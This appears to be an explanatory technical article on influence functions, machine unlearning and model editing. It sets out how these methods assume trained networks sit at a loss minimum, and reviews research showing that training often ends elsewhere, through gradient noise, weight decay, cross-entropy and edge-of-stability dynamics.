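# Editing trained neural networks that are not at a minimum of their loss

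## What do methods that change a trained model assume about it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. A training algorithm compares the network's outputs with a set of examples, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the error, and repeats this until someone decides to stop. No single weight in the trained network corresponds to a single training example, so an owner who later wants to remove something from the model cannot look it up and delete it.

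Developers may want to change a trained model for several reasons. A person may ask a company to erase their records, and a model that has memorised them is in effect another copy. Some of the training data may be mislabelled or planted by an attacker. The model may give an outdated answer, have a habit its developers want to remove, or have learned something that would help someone build a weapon. When the problem is in the data, the clean remedy is to retrain from scratch without the bad examples, but Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) write in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that doing this for every set of examples one might ask about is infeasible for all but the simplest models. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that start from the trained weights and calculate the change directly. Many of these methods assume that the weights are exactly at a minimum of the training loss, but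 training of large networks often stops elsewhere.

Influence estimation, unlike the other methods in this section, leaves the model unchanged. From the trained weights, the training data and a chosen training example, it estimates how the weights, or the model's error on a test question, would differ if that example had not been in the training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, data curation and paying the data's rights holders among the uses of these estimates.

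Unlearning takes the trained weights, a forget set (the data whose effect must be removed) and usually the retain set (the rest of the training data). It aims to return the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced.

In model editing, the user specifies a change in behaviour instead of a set of data. For example, the model should give a new answer to a question or stop giving a certain response. The output is again a new set of weights. There is no retrained model to compare the result with, so people judge an edit by whether the intended behaviour changed and everything else stayed the same. Some factual edits have closed-form solutions, which have their own requirements.

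### Loss, slope and curvature

The weights are θ, and the training loss J(θ) is the average error over the N training examples. With only two weights, one can picture J as a landscape, where the weights are the map coordinates and the loss is the height. The gradient ∇J is the vector of slopes, one for each weight, and it points uphill. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights.

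The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. It records how the slopes themselves change as one moves about. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions: positive where the ground bends upwards, negative where it bends downwards, zero where it has no bend at this level of detail. Gradient and Hessian together make a local map of the loss. For a small move δ,

J(θ + δ) ≈ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

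A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. Grosse's course notes, *Taylor Approximations*, classify these points by the eigenvalues of the Hessian. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, because the function increases in every direction. If all are negative, it is a local maximum, and if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives x² − y² as an example of a saddle. Its gradient is zero at the origin, but moving away from the origin increases the function along x and decreases it along y. When some eigenvalues are zero and none is negative, the test is inconclusive. For example, −w⁴ has zero slope and zero curvature at w = 0, but that point is a maximum.

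A convex loss never bends downwards, and every local minimum of it is also a global one. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks almost always have non-convex ones.

One more tool is needed, the Newton step. Take the local map above and ask which move δ makes its slope zero. The condition is ∇J + Hδ = 0, so

δ = −H⁻¹∇J.

If the loss is exactly quadratic and curves upwards in every direction, a single Newton step reaches the minimum from any starting point. But the step moves toward a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a saddle or a maximum instead. For example, at the point (1, 1) on x² − y², the gradient is (2, −2) and the Hessian has 2 and −2 on its diagonal. The Newton step is therefore (−1, −1), which lands on the saddle at the origin, even though the function decreases without limit along y.

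### The influence formula, step by step

The derivation below follows Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Let ℓ(z, θ) be the error on a single training example z, and suppose that training has reached θ*, the minimum of J. Instead of deleting z at a stroke, turn its weight down gradually by an amount ε:

Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε ℓ(z, θ).

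At ε = 0, Q is the original loss. At ε = 1/N, the term for z cancels, leaving the loss on the other N − 1 examples, up to a constant factor that does not move the minimum. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize Q for a given ε. We know that θ(0) is θ*, and we want to find θ(1/N).

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε along the way

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This equation fixes θ(ε) without giving a formula for it. The implicit function theorem fills the gap. Suppose the equation holds at ε = 0, and suppose the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights is invertible there; that matrix is H, the Hessian of J at θ*. Then for small ε exactly one smooth curve of solutions passes through θ*. Because the curve is smooth, one can differentiate the equation along it. The first term gives the Hessian of J times θ′(ε). The second gives −∇ℓ, plus a piece with a factor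 of ε that disappears at ε = 0. What is left is

H θ′(0) = ∇ℓ(z, θ*), and therefore θ′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

This is the speed and direction in which the minimum sets off as z begins to fade out. The influence formula follows that direction in a straight line all the way to ε = 1/N:

θ(1/N) ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

The vector ∇ℓ(z, θ*) points towards higher error on z, which is where one would expect the weights to drift once z no longer pulls on them. The factor H⁻¹ makes the drift long in directions of low curvature and short in directions of high curvature. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, read it as the resistance that the other training points put up: where a move would cost them little, the loss of z shifts the weights a long way. To estimate the effect on a test example, multiply by the slope of its error:

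(1/N) ∇ℓ(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

A positive value means that removing z would raise the error on the test example. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign because they increase the weight of z instead of decreasing it.

So far this is only an estimate about an unchanged model. But the formula yields a vector with one entry per weight, and adding that vector to the weights is already an unlearning method, with z as the forget set. For a larger forget set, one adds up the vectors of its members. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that this takes little computation, because a single inversion of the Hessian and one gradient per training example are enough for any forget set chosen later.

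### Where the minimum enters

The derivation uses the minimum in two places.

One assumption is that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained weights, ∇J(θ*) = 0. The curve θ(ε) starts at θ* only because of this. Koh and Liang use the assumption when they expand the gradient of the reweighted loss around θ*. The resulting Newton step contains both ∇J(θ*) and the gradient of the loss on z, and they drop ∇J(θ*) because θ* minimises J.

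Unlearning relies on the same fact, but less obviously. The natural way to remove a forget set's influence is to take a Newton step on the retain set's loss, which requires the sum of the gradients over the retain set. That set may be nearly all of the training data. At a minimum, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so the retain set's sum equals the forget set's sum with the sign reversed and can be computed from a few gradients instead of millions. Rubinstein and Hopkins make this substitution in one line and note that it holds because the weights are a local optimum.

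The derivation also requires the Hessian H to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. If any eigenvalue is zero, H⁻¹ does not exist. If some are negative and none are zero, H⁻¹ exists and the calculation can still be done, but the curve follows a stationary point that is not a minimum, so it does not describe the solution that training on the reduced data would aim for.

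The computation also requires H to be positive definite. For a network with p weights, forming and inverting H takes on the order of Np² + p³ operations, which is impractical when p is in the millions. Koh and Liang avoid forming H by using products of H with vectors, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. One of their methods finds H⁻¹v as the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. A faster one sums the series v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …. If H has a negative eigenvalue, the expression has no minimum and the terms of the series grow instead of shrinking.

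Methods differ in how much they assume. Koh and Liang assume that the loss is strictly convex everywhere, and so does *Concept Influence* (2026), which notes that influence functions typically rely on a unique global minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) assumes only a local minimum, with a zero gradient and an invertible Hessian there. These weaker assumptions are better suited to neural networks, since nobody takes their losses to be convex. But a method that relies on them finds the minimum close to θ*, and a fresh training run might end up in a different one. Sindlinger and colleagues say that neural networks usually lack a positive Hessian, even at a true minimum.

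### Five numbers

Every condition of the formula holds in this example, which is small enough to check by hand. The training data are the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The model has one weight θ, and its error on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The gradient of the training loss is θ − 4 and the Hessian is 1, so the minimum is θ* = 4, the mean of the data.

If we remove the 8, the remaining four numbers have a mean of 3, which is what retraining would give. The gradient of the error on 8 at θ* = 4 is 4 − 8 = −4, so the formula's prediction is 4 + (1/5) × 1 × (−4) = 3.2.

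The formula's estimate has the right direction but only four fifths of the right size. The reweighted loss has its minimum where (θ − 4) − ε(θ − 8) = 0, which gives θ(ε) = (4 − 8ε)/(1 − ε). The slope of this curve is −4 at ε = 0 but −6.25 at ε = 1/5, so a straight line drawn from the starting slope falls short. The curve steepens because the Hessian shrinks as the 8 loses weight. Each number contributes a fifth of the curvature, so removing one lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.8, while the formula still uses 1.

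A Newton step on the reduced data uses the right curvature. It moves θ by −0.8/0.8 = −1 and reaches 3 exactly, because the loss is quadratic. However, every new forget set needs a new Hessian inverse. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a compromise, the rescaled influence function, which computes the Newton step for each example separately and adds the results. In regression models, this multiplies each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's share of the curvature. Here h is 1/5 for every number. The values of θ after removal are as follows.

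| Numbers removed | Retraining | Influence formula | Rescaled formula | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 and 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2 |

With N numbers instead of five, the formula recovers a fraction (N − 1)/N of the true shift when one number is removed, which is 99.9 per cent for a thousand numbers. A large dataset does not guarantee a small error, because the error depends on the number of examples relative to the number of weights. A model with many weights has directions in which only a handful of examples supply any curvature, and removing one of them can change H substantially.

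Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the plain influence formula, the rescaled version and the Newton step using logistic regression on image, email and audio data. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training examples and refitted the model each time. The plain formula typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the other two methods estimated it closely. When they reduced the number of examples but kept the number of weights fixed, the plain formula became less accurate and the rescaled version remained accurate.

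A companion paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), proves a theorem comparing the Newton step with the influence formula. It covers logistic regression on n examples with d random Gaussian features, where k randomly chosen examples are removed and both k and d are far below √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the average error of the Newton step grows as kd/n², and the average gap between the Newton step and the influence formula grows as (k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n². When d is much larger than k, the gap is larger than the Newton step's error by a factor of about √(d/k), so nearly all of the influence formula's error comes from ignoring the change in the Hessian.

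The formula has this error even at a perfect minimum of a convex loss. When it underestimates on a neural network, some or all of the shortfall may therefore come from this error rather than from unfinished training.

### From robust statistics to neural networks

The formula's precursors go back to an expansion that the mathematician Richard von Mises published in the 1940s, and Louis Jaeckel worked out a close relative, the infinitesimal jackknife, at Bell Laboratories in 1972. The name comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied a curve that he described as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". It shows how far an estimate moves when a tiny amount of data is added at a given value. As that value becomes more extreme, the movement grows without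 limit for the mean but levels off for the median, and the median is robust in this sense.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, put the idea to practical use. His measure scores each data point by its influence on a least squares fit. It combines how badly the line fits the point with how strongly the point's position lets it pull on the line. Statisticians still use it to decide which observations to check again. In 1981, Daryl Pregibon applied a single Newton step to logistic regression and found it very accurate for removing one observation. Datasets were tiny then, and exact answers could be computed. One that Cook and Sanford Weisberg analysed in 1980 had 24 observations, and the model fitted to it had 10 coefficients.

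Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017, and the fast products with the Hessian made this possible. They first checked it where the theory applies, on a logistic regression with 7,840 weights trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took a test image that the model got wrong and picked the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss. They then removed each of these in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the real ones.

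They then flipped the spam label on a random tenth of about 4,100 emails and used influence scores to choose which emails a person should check first. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than choosing emails by training loss or at random. In another experiment, they altered hospital data so that only four children remained in the training set, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential training case.

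An attacker can use the same tool. Koh and Liang took 591 photographs of dogs and fish that a model classified correctly. For 335 of them, they flipped the prediction by making an invisibly small change to a single training image and retraining. They kept the network's lower layers frozen, so training amounted to logistic regression on fixed features.

Koh and Liang knew that most networks do not meet the conditions. Training that stops early, or that uses a non-convex loss, ends at weights other than the minimum the derivation assumes, and the Hessian there can have negative eigenvalues. To handle this, they added a positive number to every eigenvalue, which is called damping, and found that the estimates stayed informative on a small network that had not converged.

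## Do trained networks end at a minimum of their loss?

Koh and Liang added damping because they expected some networks to stop short of a minimum. Discussing how often this happens takes care, because people use "converged" to mean four different things: the loss has stopped falling, the gradient is zero, the curvature is nowhere negative, or the weights have stopped moving. The influence formula needs a zero gradient and positive curvature in every direction, but developers usually look at the loss curve, which shows only whether the loss has stopped falling.

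Even in very small cases, some of the four properties can hold without the others. In the table, each training step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the weights.

| Case | Loss level? | Gradient zero? | Free of negative curvature? | Weights still? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent started exactly at the saddle of x² − y² | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The five numbers of the last section, with one drawn at random for each step | on average | no | yes | no |
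| Learning rate cut to zero halfway down a slope | yes | no | depends on the slope | yes |
| One weight w with the error log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows | nearly | nearly | yes | no |

A loss curve can look flat while the loss is still fluctuating. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* that the usual curve averages the loss over a whole epoch (one pass through the training data) while the weights keep changing. When they computed the loss at the last weights of each epoch, the curve was much more jagged.

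### How large is the gradient when training stops?

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stretch, the loss levelled off, but the norm (length) of the full gradient stayed roughly the same.

They then checked whether the result came from runs that were too short or a learning rate that was too high. They repeated the training at constant rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and extended the 0.01 run from 90 epochs to 300. The long run made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and its gradient norm did not fall. Smaller learning rates gave larger gradient norms.

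A gradient computed from a sample of the data contains sampling noise, which makes it look longer than it is. If the true gradient were zero, each doubling of the sample would shorten the estimate by about 30 per cent. On ImageNet the estimate fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with about 160,000 images. The last two increases in sample size changed it by only 0.01 each, so most of the remaining 0.70 is real.

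Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the pattern was specific to ResNet101, whose activation functions have kinks where the gradient jumps. They trained a four-layer Transformer-XL, a language model they describe as differentiable, on the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles. They saw the same pattern at three constant learning rates and with a gradually falling one.

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured the gradient norm in four more settings. They used the full training set for the image classifiers and samples of 100,000 for the language models.

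| Network | Data | Length of training | Gradient norm during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, small images in ten classes | 200 epochs | falls |
| BERT, 110 million weights | C4, web text | 1 million steps | falls with the AdamW optimiser |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | The Pile, mixed text | 1 million steps | hardly falls |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | several cuts in the learning rate | rises |

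In the GPT-2 and ImageNet runs, the loss was still improving, so the gradient was not zero. The two ResNet18 rows have the same architecture but opposite results, which suggests that the amount and difficulty of the data matter more than the type of network.

### Is the curvature negative anywhere?

The best evidence on curvature in language models comes from Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Their models had between 43 million and 787 million weights. They found negative curvature throughout pretraining, but after the first few per cent of training it was generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature.

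This is hard to measure because the usual method computes the Hessian on one minibatch, the small random batch of examples used for a single training step, which exaggerates negative curvature. Suppose two batches have curvatures of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) along the same two directions. Each batch has a negative eigenvalue, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is positive in both directions. Cai and colleagues estimated the full Hessian's smallest eigenvalue iteratively and avoided most of this bias by drawing new batches at each step.

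They also rescaled the Hessian to match their optimiser, AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step size separately, and added a small positive term for weight decay. Neither change can turn a positive curvature negative, so the original Hessian also has negative eigenvalues.

Most studies of neural networks find a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest, so a negative eigenvalue a tenth the size of the largest one may still be as large as most of the positive ones. Cai and colleagues show one consequence of negative curvature. When they replaced the true loss with its local quadratic approximation, training diverged at every learning rate, because the approximation falls without limit along the negative direction. Training on the true loss from the same weights stayed stable.

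Cai and colleagues note that studies between 2016 and 2019 had already reported small negative eigenvalues on small image and synthetic datasets. The evidence is missing for the largest models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) describes directly measuring even the largest eigenvalue as computationally prohibitive for large language models. The claim that models with hundreds of billions of weights also end with negative curvature is an inference from models about a thousand times smaller.

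### Why does training stop elsewhere?

The simplest reason a trained network is not at a minimum of its loss is that someone stopped the training. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) describes the common practice of stopping once the training loss settles near some value, even though the weights would keep changing substantially if training continued. For language models, the computing budget often sets the length of training in advance.

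**Gradient noise** keeps the weights moving even when they reach the minimum. In the example with the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the minimum is θ = 4, and the gradients of the five errors there are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. They cancel in the full gradient, but a step that uses only one number usually moves θ away from 4. At a learning rate of 0.1, θ eventually keeps moving around 4 at a typical distance of 0.65. At 0.01, the typical distance is 0.20. The full gradient is θ − 4, so its typical size equals the typical distance.

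A smaller learning rate therefore helps here, whereas on ImageNet it went with a larger gradient. Zhang and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. Once the average loss has settled, the downhill progress made by the steps must balance the damage done by overshooting. This makes the mean squared gradient proportional to

learning rate × curvature along the step × mean squared minibatch gradient.

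The curvature in the five-number example is always 1. In real networks, it tends to rise when the learning rate falls, towards a limit of about 2 divided by the learning rate. On ImageNet, the noise in the minibatch gradients also rose. Together, these increases can outweigh the effect of the smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues call their argument somewhat speculative.

**Cross-entropy**, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If a network can classify every training example correctly, it can usually lower this loss further by scaling up its outputs, which makes it more confident. The loss then has no minimum at any finite weights. For example, the one-weight loss log(1 + e^(−w)) keeps falling as w grows. At w = 10, both the loss and the size of its gradient are about 0.000045, so training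 appears to be over. But the curvature is about as small, and the Newton step, which is the size of the gradient divided by the curvature, equals 1 + e^(−w). From w = 10 onwards, each step therefore increases w by slightly more than 1, so a tiny gradient doesn't prove that a minimum is near. Adding a penalty of 0.01w² creates a minimum at about w = 2.8, which is why regularised models of this kind can converge.

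A language model in pretraining usually **sees most of its text only once**, so later documents change the weights that earlier ones shaped. The same opening words can also continue in many ways, and no weights can predict all of them with certainty. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, gives this unpredictability as the reason not to expect minibatch gradients of zero in single-pass training, even near a minimum. The gradients of individual examples could still cancel in the full training loss, but a single pass doesn't guarantee this.

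**Later training stages** move the weights again. After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on other objectives, such as following instructions. Suppose the one-weight model has reached θ = 4 on the original five numbers, and is then trained briefly on 10 and 12, stopping at θ = 7. The gradient is 3 on the old data and −4 on the new, so the final weight is not at a minimum of either loss. A request to remove one of the original numbers concerns the old loss, which the last stage of training did not use.

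### Weight decay and normalisation

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their input to a standard size. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer doesn't change the network's outputs, because the layer cancels the change. Such weights are scale-invariant. Developers also often use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In ordinary gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding to the loss a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector.

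Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove that these two ingredients rule out a stationary point. They split the weights θ into a scale-invariant part ζ and a remainder ξ, so that the error f on every training example satisfies f(x, ξ, cζ) = f(x, ξ, ζ) for every positive number c. The loss is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ, ξ, ζ) + γ‖θ‖², with γ > 0.

Their proposition is that this loss has no stationary point at which ζ differs from zero.

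Because f does not change as c varies, its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 that derivative is the inner product of ζ and ∇f, the gradient with respect to ζ, so the gradient of the error is perpendicular to ζ. The gradient of the penalty with respect to ζ is 2γζ. The inner product of the total gradient and ζ is therefore 0 + 2γ‖ζ‖², which is positive, so the total gradient cannot be zero. By the same calculation, its length is at least 2γ‖ζ‖.

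Shrinking ζ always reduces the penalty without reducing accuracy, so the loss keeps falling until ζ reaches zero, where normalisation would divide by zero. Real networks add a small number ε to the divisor to prevent this. Ahn and colleagues explain that stationary points then exist only where the signal entering the layer is about as small as ε, and that the curvature there is very large, on the order of 1/ε.

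The proposition applies only to the loss with the penalty included. The average error can have a zero gradient, and if its gradient is zero at one value of ζ, it is also zero at every positive multiple of that value. Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient of the average error, so the proposition cannot by itself explain their 0.70. The proposition also requires exact scale invariance, and *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that language-model pretraining lacks this symmetry.

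Weight decay nevertheless has a visible effect on gradients late in language-model training. Defazio trained a model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens (pieces of words), and its minibatch gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. He traces the rise to a balance between two forces. For a scale-invariant layer, each gradient step is perpendicular to the weights and so lengthens them slightly, while decay shortens them. The two effects cancel when

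gradient norm / weight norm = √(2λ/η),

where λ is the strength of the decay and η the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth raises this ratio tenfold. The gradient then grows relative to the weights, although the small steps at the end of training leave it too little time to reach the new balance. When Defazio reduced the decay in proportion to the learning rate, most of the rise disappeared and the loss was lower.

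Other training runs fit this account. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that the gradient norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier with 0.002. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a weight decay of 0.5 made the gradient norm rise sharply near the end of training.

Developers normally log the gradient norm of each minibatch, which sampling noise inflates, so a large value does not show that the gradient of the full loss is large. The norm also depends on the scale of the weights. Halving scale-invariant weights doubles their gradient without changing any output, so a rising norm can reflect shrinking weights more than growing distance from a minimum.

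The weights may also settle in some respects but not others. In the training run documented in *OPEN-1B* (2026), the query and key matrices, which determine what parts of a text the model attends to, stopped growing in norm after 120 to 180 billion tokens. The value matrices, which carry the information from those parts, kept growing, but more and more slowly. Even when a matrix's norm was steady, gradient steps were still changing its entries.

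### Networks that do converge

Some networks reach a point where the gradient practically vanishes. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, the gradient norm went to zero. They had expected this because the network can fit all its training images, and with cross-entropy loss and bounded weights, the gradient must be near zero when the loss is near zero.

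A perfect fit also removes the noise. If all five numbers in the running example were 4, every single-number gradient would be zero at θ = 4, and training would stop there at any reasonable learning rate. In *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a constant learning rate and without weight decay. All came close to a perfect fit, with a loss near zero. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the current weights and the final ones shrank from epoch to epoch. The near-zero loss is stronger evidence that training ended near a minimum than the shrinking distance is, because the loss cannot be negative, whereas any run eventually gets closer to its own endpoint.

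A network's weights can keep moving even after its error is low. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) trained a network with about 820,000 weights on MNIST. It made no errors on the training data by epoch 100, but its weights kept moving through a flat region for the rest of the 200-epoch run.

A network can also converge without fitting its data. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) analysed a regression problem with n examples in d dimensions, using gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If n is large compared with d³ log d, the network ends close to the ordinary least squares solution however wide it is, even when it has enough weights to fit every example exactly. This alone would not prevent an influence calculation, for which a local minimum with positive curvature is enough.

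A non-zero gradient is compatible with a minimum in one case, when the minimum lies at a kink in the loss. ReLU, a common activation function, has a kink at zero because it is zero for negative inputs and equal to its input for positive ones. *GD doesn't make the cut* (Kumar, 2024) stresses that the minima of ReLU networks often lie at such kinks. The function |w|, for example, has its minimum at 0, but its slope is −1 everywhere to the left of 0 and 1 everywhere to the right. Gradient measurements could therefore miss a minimum in a ReLU network. Deriving an edit from the Hessian would still fail at such a minimum, because the Hessian does not exist at a kink either. Kumar adds that recent language and image models mostly use GELU, a smoother function that has no kink, so this exception does not apply to them.

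### What does lowering the learning rate achieve?

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss often drops sharply when they do. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, 2024) explains this by picturing the pretraining loss as a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along its floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides but travel quickly downstream. When the rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the weights settle near the river, where the loss is lower than on the slopes.

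The function 50y² − 0.1x is a valley of this kind, with the river along x. At y = 0.1, the gradient across the valley is 10, which is 100 times the magnitude of the gradient along the river, −0.1. Bringing y to zero lowers the loss by 0.5 and leaves only the gradient along the river, where the curvature is zero. If the loss landscape of a real network has this shape, lowering the learning rate brings the network closer to the valley floor but not to a minimum, because the river continues downhill. Wen conjectures that pretraining has a river valley landscape and shows that such a landscape can arise in a simple language task.

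Measurements support parts of this explanation. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the learning rate before the decay was often close to the highest at which the local quadratic map is stable, after correcting for negative curvature. After a large enough cut, the rate stayed well below that limit for the rest of the run. The negative curvature persisted across learning-rate schedules. *Benchmarking Optimizers* found that schedules with a long constant phase and a rapid decay ended with lower gradient norms than the alternatives. The lower norms are consistent with less bouncing, but the late rise in gradient norm that Defazio observed under a different schedule shows that weight decay can hide the effect.

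Larger batches also reduce noise. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million weights and found that late in training, the shape of the loss around the weights depended mainly on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. Their theory assumes that the weights are already close to a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, which is hard to reconcile with the negative eigenvalues that Cai and colleagues measured in models of similar size.

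The weights can also stop moving just because the learning rate falls. Kumar observes that many schedules cut the rate by a constant factor at regular intervals, so the rates have a finite sum, whereas the convergence theorems require an infinite one. If the stages are equally long and the rate is cut tenfold after each, the rates in all later stages add up to only a ninth of the sum for the first. As long as the gradients stay bounded, the weights must then converge, even if the gradient is not zero where they end up.

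### A settled distribution instead of a settled point

Zhang and colleagues propose describing the end of training by how often the weights visit each region, rather than by which point they reach. In the five-number example with a learning rate of 0.1, θ never stops changing, but after many steps its values form a stable distribution centred on 4. If θ is drawn from that distribution, it has the same distribution after another training step. Mathematicians call such a distribution an invariant measure. Under it, the average loss is the same before and after a step, although each step changes the weights.

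The same thing can happen without random sampling. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, for which theory guarantees convergence at learning rates below 0.02. At 0.01, the weights reached a stationary point. At 0.04, they ended up jumping among a few points indefinitely, while the time averages of the loss and the gradient norm both settled. The average gradient norm stayed above zero because gradient descent moves the weights only where the gradient is nonzero.

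For neural networks with weight decay and suitably small initial weights, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average change in loss per step shrinks towards zero, at a rate of about 1/√n after n steps. The result is modest, because if the weights stay within bounds, the loss does too, and a bounded loss cannot keep falling by a fixed amount per step. The theorem explains how a loss curve can flatten while the gradient stays large, but it does not show how low the loss is or guarantee that the distribution of the weights settles. Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample from dynamical systems theory in which the running averages never approach a limit.

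Chandramoorthy and colleagues argue that expecting a network's behaviour to settle is more realistic than expecting its weights to, partly because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. They trained four copies of VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. The weights of the second layer followed clearly different paths, but the test accuracies of all four copies settled into the same distribution.

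These results concern averages over many sets of weights, but someone who wants to edit a network has only one set, usually the last. Zhang and colleagues leave open what can be said about the last set.

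## What does training at the edge of stability mean for later edits?

To remove an example's influence from a trained network, one has to work out how far that example moved the final weights. Training usually continues after the example is used, and the later steps may erase, preserve or enlarge its effect, depending on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss.

### The multiplier 1 − ηλ

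Take a loss that is quadratic along one eigenvector of the Hessian, ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a gradient step with learning rate η turns x into

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

After t steps, the displacement is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its original size. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, the displacement shrinks steadily. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it than before. Above 2, each step lands further away on the opposite side, and the weights diverge. The highest curvature at which gradient descent stays stable is therefore 2/η. Negative curvature makes the multiplier larger than 1, so displacements in that direction grow at any learning rate.

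*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic that has curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in the steep direction by −0.8, and the run converges. At 0.11 the multiplier is −1.2, and the run diverges even though the shallow direction is still converging.

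### Sharpness climbs to the limit

Textbooks therefore advise keeping the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that when neural networks are trained, even a learning rate that is safe at the start comes to exceed this limit. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images for every step. The learning rate was 0.01, so the sharpness had to stay below 200. Instead it rose to 200, and they call this tendency to rise progressive sharpening. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

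The swings stayed bounded in the network, though they would have grown forever on a quadratic loss. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over long stretches.

Cohen and colleagues saw training at the edge of stability in eleven small architectures with two different losses, in a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. Sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Avoiding the regime is possible but takes many more steps. When they approximated training with infinitely small steps, the sharpness of one classifier, a VGG network, rose from about 6 to more than 2,200. Staying below the stability limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared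 with 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16.

### Why the swings stay bounded

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training does not diverge. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Their simplified model is

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ,  yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2).

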